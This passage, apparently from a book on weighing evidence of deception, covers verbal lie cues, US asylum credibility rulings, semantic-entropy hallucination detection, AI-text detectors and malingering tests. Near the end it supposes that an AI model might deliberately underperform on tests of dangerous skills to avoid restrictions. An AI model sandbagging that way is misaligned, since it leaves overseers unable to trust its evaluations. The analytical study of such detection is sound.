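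The researchers analysed only the parts of the walk that all three groups could describe truthfully. Liars still used more common knowledge details than truth tellers in those parts, such as saying that they "eventually" got to the park. The effect size was 1.12 for liars who hid one meeting and 1.30 for those who hid more, roughly three times the effect size for invented stories in the 2021 meta-analysis. About 13% of truth tellers would use more of these details than the average liar who hid one meeting.

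Common knowledge details were one of six cues tested. The other five, including complications and the amount of detail, showed no reliable overall difference. Vrij, Leal and colleagues used a stricter threshold because they were testing six cues, and the result for common knowledge details passed it easily. They note that they analysed only a short part of the walk, which leaves less room for cues to appear.

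The researchers had expected liars to say afterwards that they had tried to keep their accounts simple. Liars reported this no more often than truth tellers, and both groups often said they had tried to be detailed. Still, participants who did try to keep things simple used more common knowledge details. Liars may have used general terms without planning to, perhaps because they were busy avoiding the gap in their accounts.

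The experiment did not include people who left something out for an innocent reason. A person who skips a visit to a clinic because it is private might describe the rest of the day in the same general terms. So common knowledge details could indicate that someone is holding something back, whatever the motive. The examiner would then need to compare liars with discreet honest people as well as with people who tell all they know.

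### Laboratory lies and liars who know the cues

In these experiments, people lie because a researcher tells them to. Participants in the surveillance study could win up to £150 for being convincing, and expected to have to write a report if they failed. A suspect or an asylum seeker has far more to lose and may have weeks to prepare.

Amado and colleagues found a larger average effect across all the criteria in five field studies of sexual offences and partner violence (0.67) than in experiments (0.25). But in real cases researchers often have to infer who told the truth. As Oberlader and colleagues point out, some studies count an accusation as true if the accused confessed, and a guilty person is more likely to confess when the accuser's statement is detailed and convincing. True accusations with less detailed or convincing statements are therefore more likely to be left out of the confirmed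 cases, which makes the criteria look better than they are.

Publication bias is harder to assess than usual. Unpublished studies often find smaller effects than published ones, but Oberlader and colleagues found larger effects in unpublished work. Amado and colleagues warn that researchers also distorted results by leaving out criteria that hadn't worked or that they expected not to work. When Vrij and colleagues used a standard correction that estimates what missing studies would have found, the effect for complications fell only from 0.58 to 0.54.

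A bigger worry is that all 14 studies in that meta-analysis came from Vrij's laboratory. Its members say they can't rule out that their own way of defining and coding the cues produces the effects. The results are also unusually uniform for psychology, which may reflect the similar tasks and small samples. The closest comparison from a wider set of studies is CBCA's unexpected complications criterion, which showed a much smaller effect, though its narrower definition may explain some of the difference. Other groups need to repeat the work with different kinds of lies before anyone can rely on the exact figures.

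All of these rates also depend on liars not knowing what the examiner is counting. Amado and colleagues found only three comparisons between truth tellers and liars whom researchers had coached on the CBCA criteria. The effects were 0.37, 0.11 and -0.44, where the negative value means that the coached liars scored higher than the truth tellers. All three studies were too small to be conclusive.

Liars can also benefit from knowing the task in advance. In an experiment from *(In)Consistencies as Cues to Deception*, some participants learned before committing a mock crime that the interview would include drawing the restaurant on a plan, though they didn't know the cues to deception. In that part of the interview, they gave more details than truth tellers did, the reverse of the usual pattern.

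Some cues may be harder to imitate than others. Vrij and colleagues report that after hearing a model statement (an example of a long account), liars add about as many details as truth tellers do, but truth tellers still report more complications. However, nobody had told the people in those studies to include complications, and a liar who knows that complications sound honest could invent a few.

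The halfway threshold for complications flags 61% of ordinary liars and 39% of truth tellers. If half the liars learn to report as many complications as truth tellers do, it will flag only 50% of liars, and the likelihood ratio of a flag will fall from 1.6 to 1.3. If all of them learn, the ratio will be 1. If liars report more complications than truth tellers, an account with few complications will become evidence of honesty, and an examiner still using the old figures will suspect the wrong people. A thief who knows the cues still doesn't know whether the shop had a camera, but one who knows that the police reveal evidence late can ask what they have before answering.

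## Asylum claims judged too similar or too implausible

The events behind an asylum claim happened in another country, often with no record, so the applicant's own account may be most of the evidence. In the United States, the REAL ID Act of 2005 lists factors an immigration judge may weigh when deciding whether to believe that account. They include the applicant's manner, the account's "inherent plausibility", and its consistency with itself, with earlier statements and with other evidence, such as State Department reports on the country. A discrepancy can count even if it has no bearing on the central part of the claim, although experiments have found that liars and truth tellers change their stories about equally.

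These grounds are in regular use. In *Matter of E-N-N-* (2026), the Board of Immigration Appeals overturned a judge's finding that an applicant was credible, because the judge had not addressed "numerous inconsistencies and implausibilities" that government lawyers had pointed out.

Judges may also compare an account with the statements of other applicants. An applicant can therefore lose because their account differs too much from their own earlier statements or from the judge's idea of how people behave, or too little from the accounts of other applicants. These tests are compatible, because a true story told in the applicant's own words could pass all three. But many applicants' statements aren't in their own words, because they speak through interpreters and someone else prepares the English text.

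### Twenty-three matching passages

Mei Chai Ye came to the United States from China in 2002 and said she had undergone two forced abortions. Towards the end of her hearing, the immigration judge, Alan Vomacka, recalled a very similar statement in another case before him. The same lawyer represented both women. Vomacka marked 23 passages that matched in wording and grammar, nearly all of them in the same order. He accepted that many people in one country might suffer the same persecution, but he didn't expect two of them to describe it so similarly in writing. He put the chance of an accidental match at perhaps one in a million.

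Judge Calabresi (2007), in *Mei Chai Ye v. United States Department of Justice*, upheld the decision for the Second Circuit but warned that similarities between unrelated applicants' statements are dangerous evidence. Two applicants may have put true information into the same template, or one scribe may have written up both stories in a rigid style. The other woman may have copied Ye's true statement, or a translator may have turned two different originals into the same stock English.

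Vomacka's one-in-a-million estimate covers coincidence but none of these four possibilities. Suppose one truthful applicant in 200 has a closely matching statement for one of these reasons, and one fabricator in ten has one because people sell stories or pass them around. The likelihood ratio is then 20, which is substantial but far below a million. As with the unanimous witnesses, a small chance of a procedural error matters far more than the chance of a coincidence. A coincidental match is also more likely to come up for a judge who remembers many statements. Someone who has read 1,000 statements has 499,500 pairs to compare, so the chance of finding at least one one-in-a-million match is about 39%.

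Copying from a truthful applicant is the hardest possibility to rule out, and Calabresi acknowledged that it may be impossible to tell who copied whom. If one woman copied the other's true story, a judge who disbelieves both will reject a real victim.

Ye had several chances to explain. Her lawyer suggested that translators develop their own style, then studied Vomacka's marked copies and withdrew from the case. The lawyer had also submitted handwritten material in Chinese. Comparing the two originals would have tested his suggestion, but Vomacka couldn't read Chinese, and Calabresi mentions no such comparison. Ye's husband testified that a "Huang Li Li law firm" had helped with her application, and Vomacka suspected the firm of selling stories. The appeals court refused to rely on that suspicion because Vomacka had never told Ye about it.

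### The brother's spelling mistakes

The court asked the Board of Immigration Appeals to develop guidelines, and eight years later the Board did so in *Matter of R-K-K-* (Pauley, 2015). Under these guidelines, the judge should show the applicant the similarities that seem significant, give them a reasonable opportunity to explain, and then consider all the circumstances.

The applicant in that case was an Indian man who said that police had twice arrested and beaten him, accusing him of links to Muslim militants. His brother had won asylum in 2009 with a very similar account. The two statements shared several misspellings and gave the same times of the evening for the arrests, though the brothers' arrests were years apart. The brother wrote "we" and "us" about his second arrest because his wife was arrested with him. The applicant used the same pronouns for things that, by his own testimony,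 had happened only to him. His statement also had gaps in the spacing, as if someone had deleted words from the brother's version.

Shared errors are much better evidence of copying than shared events. Two brothers under the same suspicion may well suffer similar beatings, but that wouldn't explain why both statements misspell "believe". The brothers used the same transcriber, who could have made the spelling mistakes in both. The stray "we" is harder to explain that way, because a transcriber listening to one man describe his own arrest has no reason to write it. Somebody probably edited the brother's file, but it could as easily have been the transcriber as the applicant.

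So the examiner has two questions, whether the statement was copied and whether the claim is false, and each has its own likelihood ratio. Suppose that a particular set of errors appears in one in 500 independently written statements and in half of copied ones. The ratio in favour of copying is 250. Now suppose that 40% of false claims contain copied text and so do 10% of true ones, because some transcribers reuse old files. The ratio in favour of *falsehood* is only 4. If true and false claims were equally common to begin with, a claim known to contain copied text would still have a 20% chance of being true.

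The Board had evidence besides the text. The applicant had about three months to find the transcriber but didn't produce him, and the brother said that the applicant had written out his story in Hindi, then retracted the statement. A truthful man would have had a strong reason to find the one person who could clear up the matter, although the transcriber may have had equally strong reasons to stay away.

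Pauley also gave weight to matching details that neither person needed to mention, and added that even a few similarities can be enough if the language or the facts are distinctive. In an earlier case he cited, an applicant described a beating with a bundle of wires attached to a tennis ball, in almost the same words as an alleged cousin. Because that weapon is rare, the match is much stronger evidence than a match on "sticks" would be.

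### Two men named Singh

Cases are hardest to judge when the events match but the wording differs. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided two cases five months apart in which asylum seekers told nearly the same story. Both men said they belonged to the Mann Party, which campaigns for a separate Sikh state in India, and that members of rival parties had targeted them in 2017.

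| | Jaswinder Singh | Gurparas Singh |
|---|---|---|
| First incident | Four Congress Party members find him putting up posters, offer him money and drugs to sell, then beat him | Five members of the BJP, another party, find him putting up posters, ask him to switch parties and sell drugs, then threaten him |
| Second incident | Beaten on the way home from a religious meeting | Beaten on the way home from a blood drive |
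| Rescuers | Labourers in a nearby field | Nearby farmers |
| Police | Refuse a report, threaten arrest | Refuse a report, threaten arrest |
| Comparison statements | 20, worded differently from his | 7, some with identical sentences |
| Appeals court | Overturned the finding that he was not credible (2024) | Upheld it (2025) |

In the first case, the immigration judge remarked that Jaswinder Singh's story seemed to mirror many others from the same region. The government then produced 20 statements by other Indian applicants, with names, places and dates blacked out, and a chart with a tick for each fact they shared with Singh's. In *Singh v. Garland*, Judge Sanchez (2024), writing for two of the three judges, held that resemblance in ordinary facts was not enough to discredit his account. The chart had columns for whether the rival party tried to recruit the applicant, whether he refused,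 whether he was hurt or threatened, whether the police wouldn't help, and whether his family sent him to the United States. Nearly every viable asylum claim has to include harm, official involvement or indifference, and a journey to the United States, so truthful applicants will also get some of these ticks.

Sanchez also objected to how little anyone knew about the 20 statements. If the government had read 100 and set aside 80 that were quite different, the remaining 20 would reveal very little. Only three of the 20 involved Congress Party attacks on Mann Party members. Because details were blacked out, Singh couldn't find out who had made the statements or explain why their stories resembled his.

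How strongly the similarity suggests fabrication depends on how often truthful Mann Party members would tell this story, which is unknown. US asylum law recognises that persecution can follow a pattern, and if rival parties in Punjab regularly attack people who put up posters, many honest accounts will be alike. Suppose that 60% of fabricators use the two-attack story. If 30% of truthful applicants would tell it too, the likelihood ratio is 2. If only 1% would, the ratio is 60. The government picked its twenty statements for their resemblance, so they don't help to choose between these figures. Even a count of every Indian application wouldn't settle it, since a story may be common because the events often happen or because people often sell it.

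Judge N. Randy Smith dissented. He thought Sanchez had looked at the facts one at a time, while the immigration judge had relied on their sequence. Smith listed 23 facts that the immigration judge had found similar, and argued that so many events in the same order were more than a coincidence. The majority had cited earlier successful claims by Mann Party members as proof that honest stories can be alike, but Smith found that none of those claims followed the whole sequence. He added that if 20 out of 100 statements contained the same story, a judge should still be free to consider those 20.

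Part of the sequence is unavoidable, since nobody can refuse an offer before hearing it or report an attack before it happens. The list of 23 is also padded. It includes the attackers' use of sticks in the first attack, which appeared in only two of the 20 statements, so Singh's account differed from the other 18 on that point. But a true story need not include exactly two attacks, one while putting up posters and one on the way home from an event, with strangers breaking up both. Smith is right that this outline could be strong evidence if few honest accounts follow it, but neither he nor the majority knew how many do.

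### When the sentences match

In *Singh v. Bondi*, Judge VanDyke (2025) upheld an immigration judge's decision not to believe Gurparas Singh, because whole sentences in his statement appeared word for word in another applicant's. The immigration judge had remarked that if the claims were fingerprints, they would match. Both applicants said they were putting up posters "in a neighboring village" and later received treatment "from my village doctor". Both also said that party "goons" would kill them if they returned.

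However, Singh's own lawyer had represented the other applicant, so the shared wording could have come from a template, as Calabresi had worried. If a law office puts the same sentences into most of its clients' statements, whether or not the clients are truthful, those sentences have a likelihood ratio close to 1. The immigration judge replied that several of the other similar statements came from people the lawyer didn't represent. One of the six statements the government had submitted first also shared phrases with Singh's, though most of those phrases were short and plain, such as "I refused their offer".

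VanDyke also put weight on needless details. A party's usual methods might explain why it attacks people who are putting up posters, but not why the rescuers are so often farmers. The rural setting might explain that. If farm workers would be the rescuers in 70% of true accounts from rural Punjab and in 90% of invented ones, the detail is only about 1.3 times as likely in an invented account. The comparison statements also always placed the first encounter in a nearby or neighbouring village, never in the applicant's own. A party might send its workers to other villages, but it is less obvious why the first encounter would never happen in their own.

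The immigration judge not only disbelieved Singh but also found that he had knowingly filed a fabricated claim, which can bar a person from immigration benefits for life. The appeals court upheld both findings. Finding deliberate fabrication requires more evidence than denying asylum. An applicant has to prove their case, so a judge who can't tell whether a copied statement is true may deny asylum without deciding that the attacks never happened. To find deliberate fabrication, the judge has to conclude that the applicant probably knew the story was false, and sentences from another of the lawyer's files are weak evidence of what the client knew. Singh had also submitted statements from the village doctor, his father and a farmer who said he had rescued him, but the immigration judge decided that these did not restore his credibility. Friends and relatives can lie too, but an investigator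 could at least try to check whether a particular farmer saw a particular beating.

All three judges in the second case thought the 2024 ruling was wrong. In a concurrence that the other two joined, Judge Daniel Bress argued that it in effect requires copied language before an immigration judge may disbelieve a familiar story, and so would protect anyone careful enough to rephrase. He invited the Board, or a larger panel of the Ninth Circuit, to correct it.

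Bress is right that a rule that responds only to copied wording will miss fabricators who learn the plot and tell it in their own words. But relaxing the rule to count similar plots would also cast suspicion on truthful applicants, who can't change what happened to them even if they avoid copying anyone's sentences. A person whom political rivals really did attack twice, the first time over posters, would have to leave out true facts to look less suspicious.

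The disagreement is unresolved. IPTP's *BIA and AG Precedents Since January 2025*, a table of immigration rulings, lists a 2026 Board decision, *Matter of V-S-A-*, that clarifies the 2015 framework. According to the decision's headnotes, blacking out personal details sufficiently protects the other applicants' privacy, and a judge can use their statements even if they aren't available for questioning. This makes it easier for the government to compare statements, but it doesn't help an applicant in Jaswinder Singh's position, who needs to know where the similar stories came from. The headnotes don't address whether shared facts alone are enough. The Ninth Circuit (2026) still cited the 2024 ruling in August 2026, but on the separate question of whether an applicant could live safely elsewhere in India.

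### What judges find implausible

An account that resembles nobody else's may be judged implausible. In 2010 the psychologist Jane Herlihy and colleagues identified assumptions behind written decisions by British immigration judges, including some about how people in danger behave and what a truthful account is like. Such a study can show that judges rely on these assumptions, but not how often the assumptions lead to wrong decisions, because nobody knows for certain which applicants were truthful. The premise that Baade and Gölz found in German courts, that people describe real experiences differently from invented ones, has some experimental support. But experiments on how people describe a weekend trip provide much less evidence about whether a frightened man would go home to fetch his papers, or whether a policeman would let him.

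Judges may also overlook that only some people get far enough to apply for asylum. For example, a British tribunal found it very improbable that a prisoner could slip past six guards and over a wall. Suppose that of 100 such prisoners, 94 stay in custody, five bribe their way out and one escapes. Only the six who got out can apply for asylum abroad, so one in six potential applicants escaped, compared with one in 100 prisoners. By the earlier limit of 1/*q*, the bare claim to have escaped can't have a likelihood ratio above 6, even if every false applicant makes it. Asylum seekers as a group have had unusually bad luck followed by unusually good luck, so a judge who compares them with ordinary prisoners will find many true stories incredible.

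The same asylum claim can be doubted both for being too common and for being too unlikely. The judge who thought Jaswinder Singh's story too common among applicants also found that violence against Mann Party members was rare, especially outside Punjab, partly because two State Department reports didn't mention it. Both findings could be right if the stories are invented and the reports would have covered real attacks. Sanchez rejected the inference from the reports because they don't claim to be comprehensive. If that inference were allowed, an applicant could be suspected of copying because many others made similar claims, and also of describing something that hardly happens because few official reports mention it.

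Claims based on religious conversion raise a similar problem when a judge tests a convert's sincerity with questions about doctrine. Applicants who can't answer look as if they never believed, while those who answer fluently look as if they studied for the hearing. Suppose that 25% of sincere new converts know very little, 50% have a patchy knowledge and 25% are fluent, while insincere applicants, who tend to prepare either thoroughly or not at all, divide 40%, 20% and 40%. Ignorance and fluency would each have a likelihood ratio of 1.6 in favour of insincerity, and patchy knowledge a ratio of 0.4. Like the detective judging grief, a judge who distrusts both extremes has to count a patchy answer in the applicant's favour. Once lawyers warn their clients about the questions, sincere converts will study too, and fluency will lose most of its already small value as evidence.

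An applicant's conduct over a year or two is harder to prepare in a week. The judge in Yaowei Hou's case had a fact of this kind, since Hou attended a Spanish-language church but spoke no Spanish. That is odd, but a man choosing a church to impress an immigration court would have good reason to pick one where he could follow the service.

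## Predictability as a sign of invented answers and of machine-written text

Immigration judges have disbelieved some applicants because their stories changed and others because their stories matched other people's. Software uses similar signs to detect two different things. It flags a language model's answer as invented if the content changes when someone asks the question again, and it flags an essay as machine-written if the words are too easy to predict.

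A detector of invented answers and a detector of machine-written text can give different results for the same sentence without contradiction. Suppose a chatbot gives an obscure chemist's birthplace as Dijon, then as Lyon and Metz on later tries. The detector of machine-written text would correctly flag the first answer because its wording is fluent and predictable, and the detector of invented answers would flag it because the birthplace is unpredictable. If the chatbot answers that Paris is the capital of France, only the detector of machine-written text should flag it.

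### Semantic entropy

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses this variation to look for *confabulations*, defined as claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes gave the right protein mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, G12D.

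The reference distribution in their method is the model's own answers to the same question. The researchers ask the question several times, ten in their main experiments. They then use software to group the answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" go into one group, although the words differ. Finally, they compute the entropy of the groups. In a simple version, which *HalluScan* (2026) also uses, each group's probability p is its share of the answers:

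H = −Σ p log₂ p.

Suppose that six of ten answers to the sotorasib question say G12C, three say G12D and one says G12V. The semantic entropy is

H = 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.1 × 3.32 ≈ 1.30 bits.

If all ten answers are G12C, each worded differently, they form one group and the entropy is 0. Grouping them by wording instead of meaning would give 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten answers.

All answers to a question share one score. In the first case, the correct answer, G12C, gets the same 1.30 bits as the wrong ones, so a user who rejects every answer above 1 bit would reject a correct answer six times out of ten.

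Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of question sets and models that are now old, such as LLaMA 2. It separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUC of 0.79. Entropy that ignored meaning and a classifier trained on the models' internal states both scored 0.69. The researchers also split biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 factual claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and compared the claim with new answers to those questions. This worked better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was true.

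### False answers that never change

Ten identical answers form one group with an entropy of 0, whether they are right or wrong. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because it learned a common misconception from its training data. If enough people write that humans use only a tenth of their brains, a model may repeat it every time. *TruthfulQA* (2021), which introduced a test built around such *imitative falsehoods*, predicted that making models larger was unlikely to solve the problem.

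Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much these errors matter. They counted an error as self-consistent if the model's default answer and 15 further samples all had the same wrong meaning. Semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied, but 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors, which is mostly worse than guessing. We should expect a score below 0.5, because some true answers vary and these errors don't. For example, if a fifth of true answers vary and no errors do, the AUC is 0.4, counting ties as half.

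Larger models in the Qwen and Llama families made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent ones. Suppose a small model makes 30 varying errors and 5 self-consistent ones in 100 answers, and a larger model makes 5 of each. Resampling could catch up to 86% of the small model's errors but only half of the larger model's. The larger model is more accurate, but a check for variation will miss a greater share of its errors.

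A second model can help detect errors that a model makes consistently. A larger Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that one Qwen model consistently got wrong. When Tan and colleagues combined a probe trained on one model's activations with a probe trained on a second model's, the AUC for detecting self-consistent errors rose from 0.69–0.86 to 0.79–0.93. A second model helps less when both models learned the same misconception from the same kind of text.

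A model can give a confident wrong answer to a question it can otherwise answer correctly. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, kept only questions that a model had answered correctly in all six tries. They then put a harmless preamble before each question, such as a childlike request for help with a school project, and collected the answers that became wrong. They measured confidence in three ways, including semantic entropy, and set the threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones. By this standard, between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were confident. The same questions produced confident errors under two different preambles more often than chance would explain, so the errors weren't just random.

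In the second preamble, the model answers as Bob, the weaker of two students, who only needs to pass a hard test. Some of its errors could therefore be good imitations of a mediocre student. Confident errors also appeared with the school-project preamble, which doesn't have this problem.

In long answers, one invention can make the next look certain. A model that has written that a chemist studied in Lyon may then invent a supervisor and a thesis to fit. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compared the first claim in a run of unsupported claims with those directly after it, in four small Qwen models. The later claims were nearly four times as numerous, but their semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower. An examiner who resamples one claim at a time may therefore catch the first invention but miss the details built on it.

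### True answers that vary

Variation is also normal when a question has several right answers. A model asked ten times to name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War might say "Royalists" five times and "Parliamentarians" five times. All ten answers are true, but their entropy is 1 bit.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested semantic entropy on 539 questions, each in one version with a single right answer and another with several. The AUC fell from 0.85 on the first version to 0.65 on the second for the larger Llama model, and from 0.73 to 0.62 for GPT-4.1. It hardly changed for the smallest model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, possibly because small models often know only one of the valid answers and keep repeating it. If so, the detector penalises the better-informed model. Similar checks have the same problem on newer models. On GPT-5.6, counting the different meanings among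 the answers became useless for picking out wrong answers once several answers were valid.

The researchers also removed essential context from each question, so that nobody could answer it without asking what it meant. The five main models asked for clarification at most 3.5% of the time. They usually picked one interpretation and answered confidently, which made the uncertainty scores too low.

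Grouping by meaning also causes false alarms. One model in the 2024 experiments gave a television service's launch date as "in 1998" in one sample and "on 1 October 1998" in others. The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the software put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) describes the same problem with "in the 1920s" and "in the early 20th century". Longer answers make it worse, since two paragraphs rarely imply each other completely. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.83 between the length of a model's answers and the number of groups. If all ten answers always land in separate groups, every question scores 3.32 bits and the detector can't distinguish between questions.

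Few of the false answers in these experiments are clearly lies. A confabulated answer, such as a randomly chosen mutation, is made up, but the model need not represent it as false. An imitative falsehood is an honest error if the model hasn't learned the correct answer. The errors that Simhi and colleagues found are harder to classify because the model could answer correctly in other contexts, but this doesn't establish that it represented its answer as false at the time. Deliberate lies can have any entropy. A model told to say that fado is the national music of Spain can give that answer in all ten samples, which is an entropy of 0 bits. If it were told to name a different wrong country each time, its answers would have the maximum entropy. Detecting knowing lies therefore requires other evidence, such as answers to follow-up questions or the model's internal activations.

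### How predictability can reveal machine writing

A detector of machine-written text can use a language model to score the surprise of each word, given the words before it. The detector averages the surprise over the whole text, often expressing the result as *perplexity*:

perplexity = 2^(average surprise in bits).

A text that averages 3 bits per word has a perplexity of 8, as if the writer had chosen each word from eight equally likely ones. A text that averages 5 bits has a perplexity of 32. A detector with a threshold of 16 would flag the first text and pass the second.

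The method works to the extent that language models favour words to which they assign a high probability, while people more often choose less probable ones. As with the run of 100 heads, text is suspicious when it is too predictable. But some people also write predictably. Someone with a small English vocabulary uses common words in common patterns, which a language model also rates as probable, so their writing can look machine-written.

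In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 TOEFL practice essays from a Chinese educational forum. TOEFL is an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of these essays as machine-written, compared with about 5% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. Eighteen of the TOEFL essays were flagged by all seven detectors. These had lower perplexity than the rest, meaning a language model could predict their words more easily.

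To test whether word choice was responsible, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite the TOEFL essays with richer vocabulary. The average share flagged fell from 61% to 12%. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays, the share rose from 5% to 57%. ChatGPT had partly written both sets of revised essays, so flagging them was arguably not entirely wrong. But predictability can explain why the share fell for one set and rose for the other, which ChatGPT's involvement alone can't.

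At a false positive rate of 61%, a flag can't have a likelihood ratio above about 1.6, even if the detector catches every machine-written essay. After Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to improve its own college application essays with "literary language", the detectors caught at most 13% of them. If the same rates held for one class, a flag would be about five times as likely for an honest learner as for a cheat who had used that instruction, so it would be evidence against that kind of cheating. This comparison is rough because the two rates come from different kinds of essays.

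### Tests since 2023

The 2023 samples were small, and practice essays from a Chinese forum differ from American school essays in more than vocabulary. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) avoided the second problem by comparing manuscripts by non-native writers with the same manuscripts after a professional editor had corrected them. One of the researchers works for the editing company that supplied the texts. The table gives the share of texts that each of five of the study's 13 detectors wrongly flagged as machine-written. The texts are about 105,000 pairs from 2018 to 2022, before ChatGPT was in general use.

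| Detector | What it measures | Original flagged | Edited version flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | Average predictability | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Predictability relative to similar wordings | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| Binoculars | Predictability compared across two models | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MAGE | Patterns learned from human and machine text | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| RADAR | Patterns learned from human and machine text | 88.3% | 86.4% |

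The rates near 100% partly reflect the threshold of 0.5 that the researchers applied to every detector, whether or not it suited the method. A threshold that flagged fewer people would also miss more machine text, but the study included no machine-written texts, so it can't show how much each detector would miss. The effect of editing depends less on the threshold. The same corrections shifted MAGE's scores toward human and Fast-DetectGPT's toward machine.

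Editing by native speakers also tended to make the text slightly more predictable, which seems to conflict with the 2023 result. The likely reason is that learners' plain vocabulary makes their writing more predictable, while their grammatical mistakes make it less predictable. In 2023, ChatGPT was asked to enrich the vocabulary, whereas a professional editor mostly fixes mistakes and awkward phrasing.

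Tests of newer commercial detectors give more direct evidence against a bias against non-native writers. Turnitin reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts of under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), which adds that evidence about autistic writers is so far anecdotal. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran the detector GPTZero on 7,462 applications to an American master's programme. It flagged almost no essays from the three years before ChatGPT could have affected them, and the researchers found no higher false positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. However, GPTZero gave the researchers free access, and applicants to a competitive programme probably write better English than most people practising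 for TOEFL.

Pangram, another commercial detector, wrongly flagged only 1 of 5,000 scientific abstracts in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026). It missed between 26.5% and 45.2% of abstracts that AI had rewritten, depending on the field. Even in the field where it missed the most, a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 2,700, or about 500 if the false positive rate is really at the top of its 95% confidence interval. The 2023 finding is therefore a good reason to distrust a bare predictability score, but it doesn't show that every current detector flags most learners.

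The harder cases now involve people who used AI a little. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of published abstracts after light AI editing, and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. Both missed more than 96% of AI rewrites that had been further altered to sound human. In 2023, a learner could escape suspicion by asking ChatGPT for better vocabulary. With these newer detectors, the same request might get the essay flagged, while a student who disguises a fully machine-written essay may pass.

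### The student with two styles

Suppose a student writes correct but plain English, and her teacher's simple predictability score flags her first essay as machine-written. After a term with a tutor, she hands in a livelier essay that passes the detector, but the teacher says it doesn't sound like her. She is in a double bind because the teacher compared the first essay with machine writing and the second with her own past work.

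Suppose 60 of 100 honest learners in her position write as plainly as before and fail the first comparison, and another 30 improve enough to fail the second. Since 90% of honest learners fail one or the other, a failure has a likelihood ratio of at most 1.1 and could raise the probability of cheating from 20% to no more than 22%. These figures are hypothetical, because none of the studies above measured how much honest students' style changes over a term.

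A better approach is to compare the essay with the student's supervised classroom writing. If that is just as plain, the plainness of her homework is no reason to suspect a machine. A sudden change in style is better evidence, but good teaching can also cause one. Her drafts, or her explanation of why she chose particular words, would help more, since a student who revised the essay herself should find both easier to provide than one who pasted in a machine's version.

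Relying on a reader's impression also has drawbacks. Admissions officers in the master's programme study separated human from machine essays with an AUC of 0.70. GPTZero gave a different classification to about a third of the essays they thought more likely to be AI-written. The officers also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for measured quality and for whether GPTZero had flagged the essays.

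Even a correct flag shows only that a machine wrote the essay. The essay may still be true, and a student can lie in an essay without using AI. The master's applicants, however, had to sign a statement that they hadn't used generative AI, and in 2025 GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 56% of them. An applicant who had ChatGPT write an essay and then knowingly signed lied in the statement, even if everything in the essay was true.

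## Deliberate underperformance on tests

Some people want to look less able than they are, such as a defendant who falsely claims to have lost his memory. An AI model might have a similar reason to do badly on a test of dangerous skills if a high score would lead to restrictions. An examiner who sees a low score has to decide whether the test-taker can't do better or chose not to.

### Scoring worse than a guesser

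Psychologists check claims of memory loss or blindness with *symptom validity tests*. In a common version, the examiner shows a patient some drawings, then presents each one beside a new drawing and asks which the patient saw before. Someone who remembers nothing has to guess and will get about half the answers right. On 50 questions, a guesser will get 17 or fewer right about 1.6% of the time. A person who scores that low probably recognised many of the right answers and avoided them.

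Real and pretended ignorance usually look alike, but real ignorance rarely produces a score of 17 or lower. Under the earlier limit of 1/*q*, the likelihood ratio for such a score could be up to 61. If 30% of people who fake memory loss score 17 or lower, the ratio is about 18, which would raise a 20% probability of faking to 82%.

Tsuji (2023), in *Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering*, describes a theft suspect who was pretending to have an intellectual disability. Tsuji repeatedly showed him two small sets of coins and asked which was worth more. He picked the wrong set more than ten times in a row, and a guesser would get ten in a row wrong only about once in 1,000 attempts. But people can also be wrong every time because they honestly follow a bad rule. If the less valuable set always had more coins, a suspect who chose by counting coins would give the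 same answers. An examiner can rule this out by varying which set has more coins.

Faulty equipment can have the same effect. *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry* recommends setting both a lower and an upper threshold for hearing tests, but says that a score below the lower one may reflect a technical or procedural error instead of faking. For example, if someone has swapped the labels on two response buttons, a patient who hears perfectly will get nearly everything wrong.

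A score near 50% doesn't rule out faking, because a person who knows every answer can still choose at random. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) notes that a substantial proportion of fakers do this and that the test misses them. In the example above, 70% of fakers and 98% of guessers score above 17, so a score in that range lowers the probability of faking only from 20% to 15%. One check that Orthey and colleagues studied looks at the order of right and wrong answers, because people who imitate chance may avoid long runs, like the diarist who writes "toast" on exactly every tenth day.

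Examiners can also compare the score with those of real patients. The Test of Memory Malingering has 50 two-choice questions that look harder than they are. According to *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts*, fakers wrongly assume that people with memory problems can't do them, so examiners become suspicious at scores of about 45 or below. A score of 35 is far too high to come from guessing but lower than most genuine patients would get. This comparison catches more fakers, but a score of 35 is less conclusive than a score of 17, since a patient with unusually severe memory loss might also get 35.

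### Models that favour one letter

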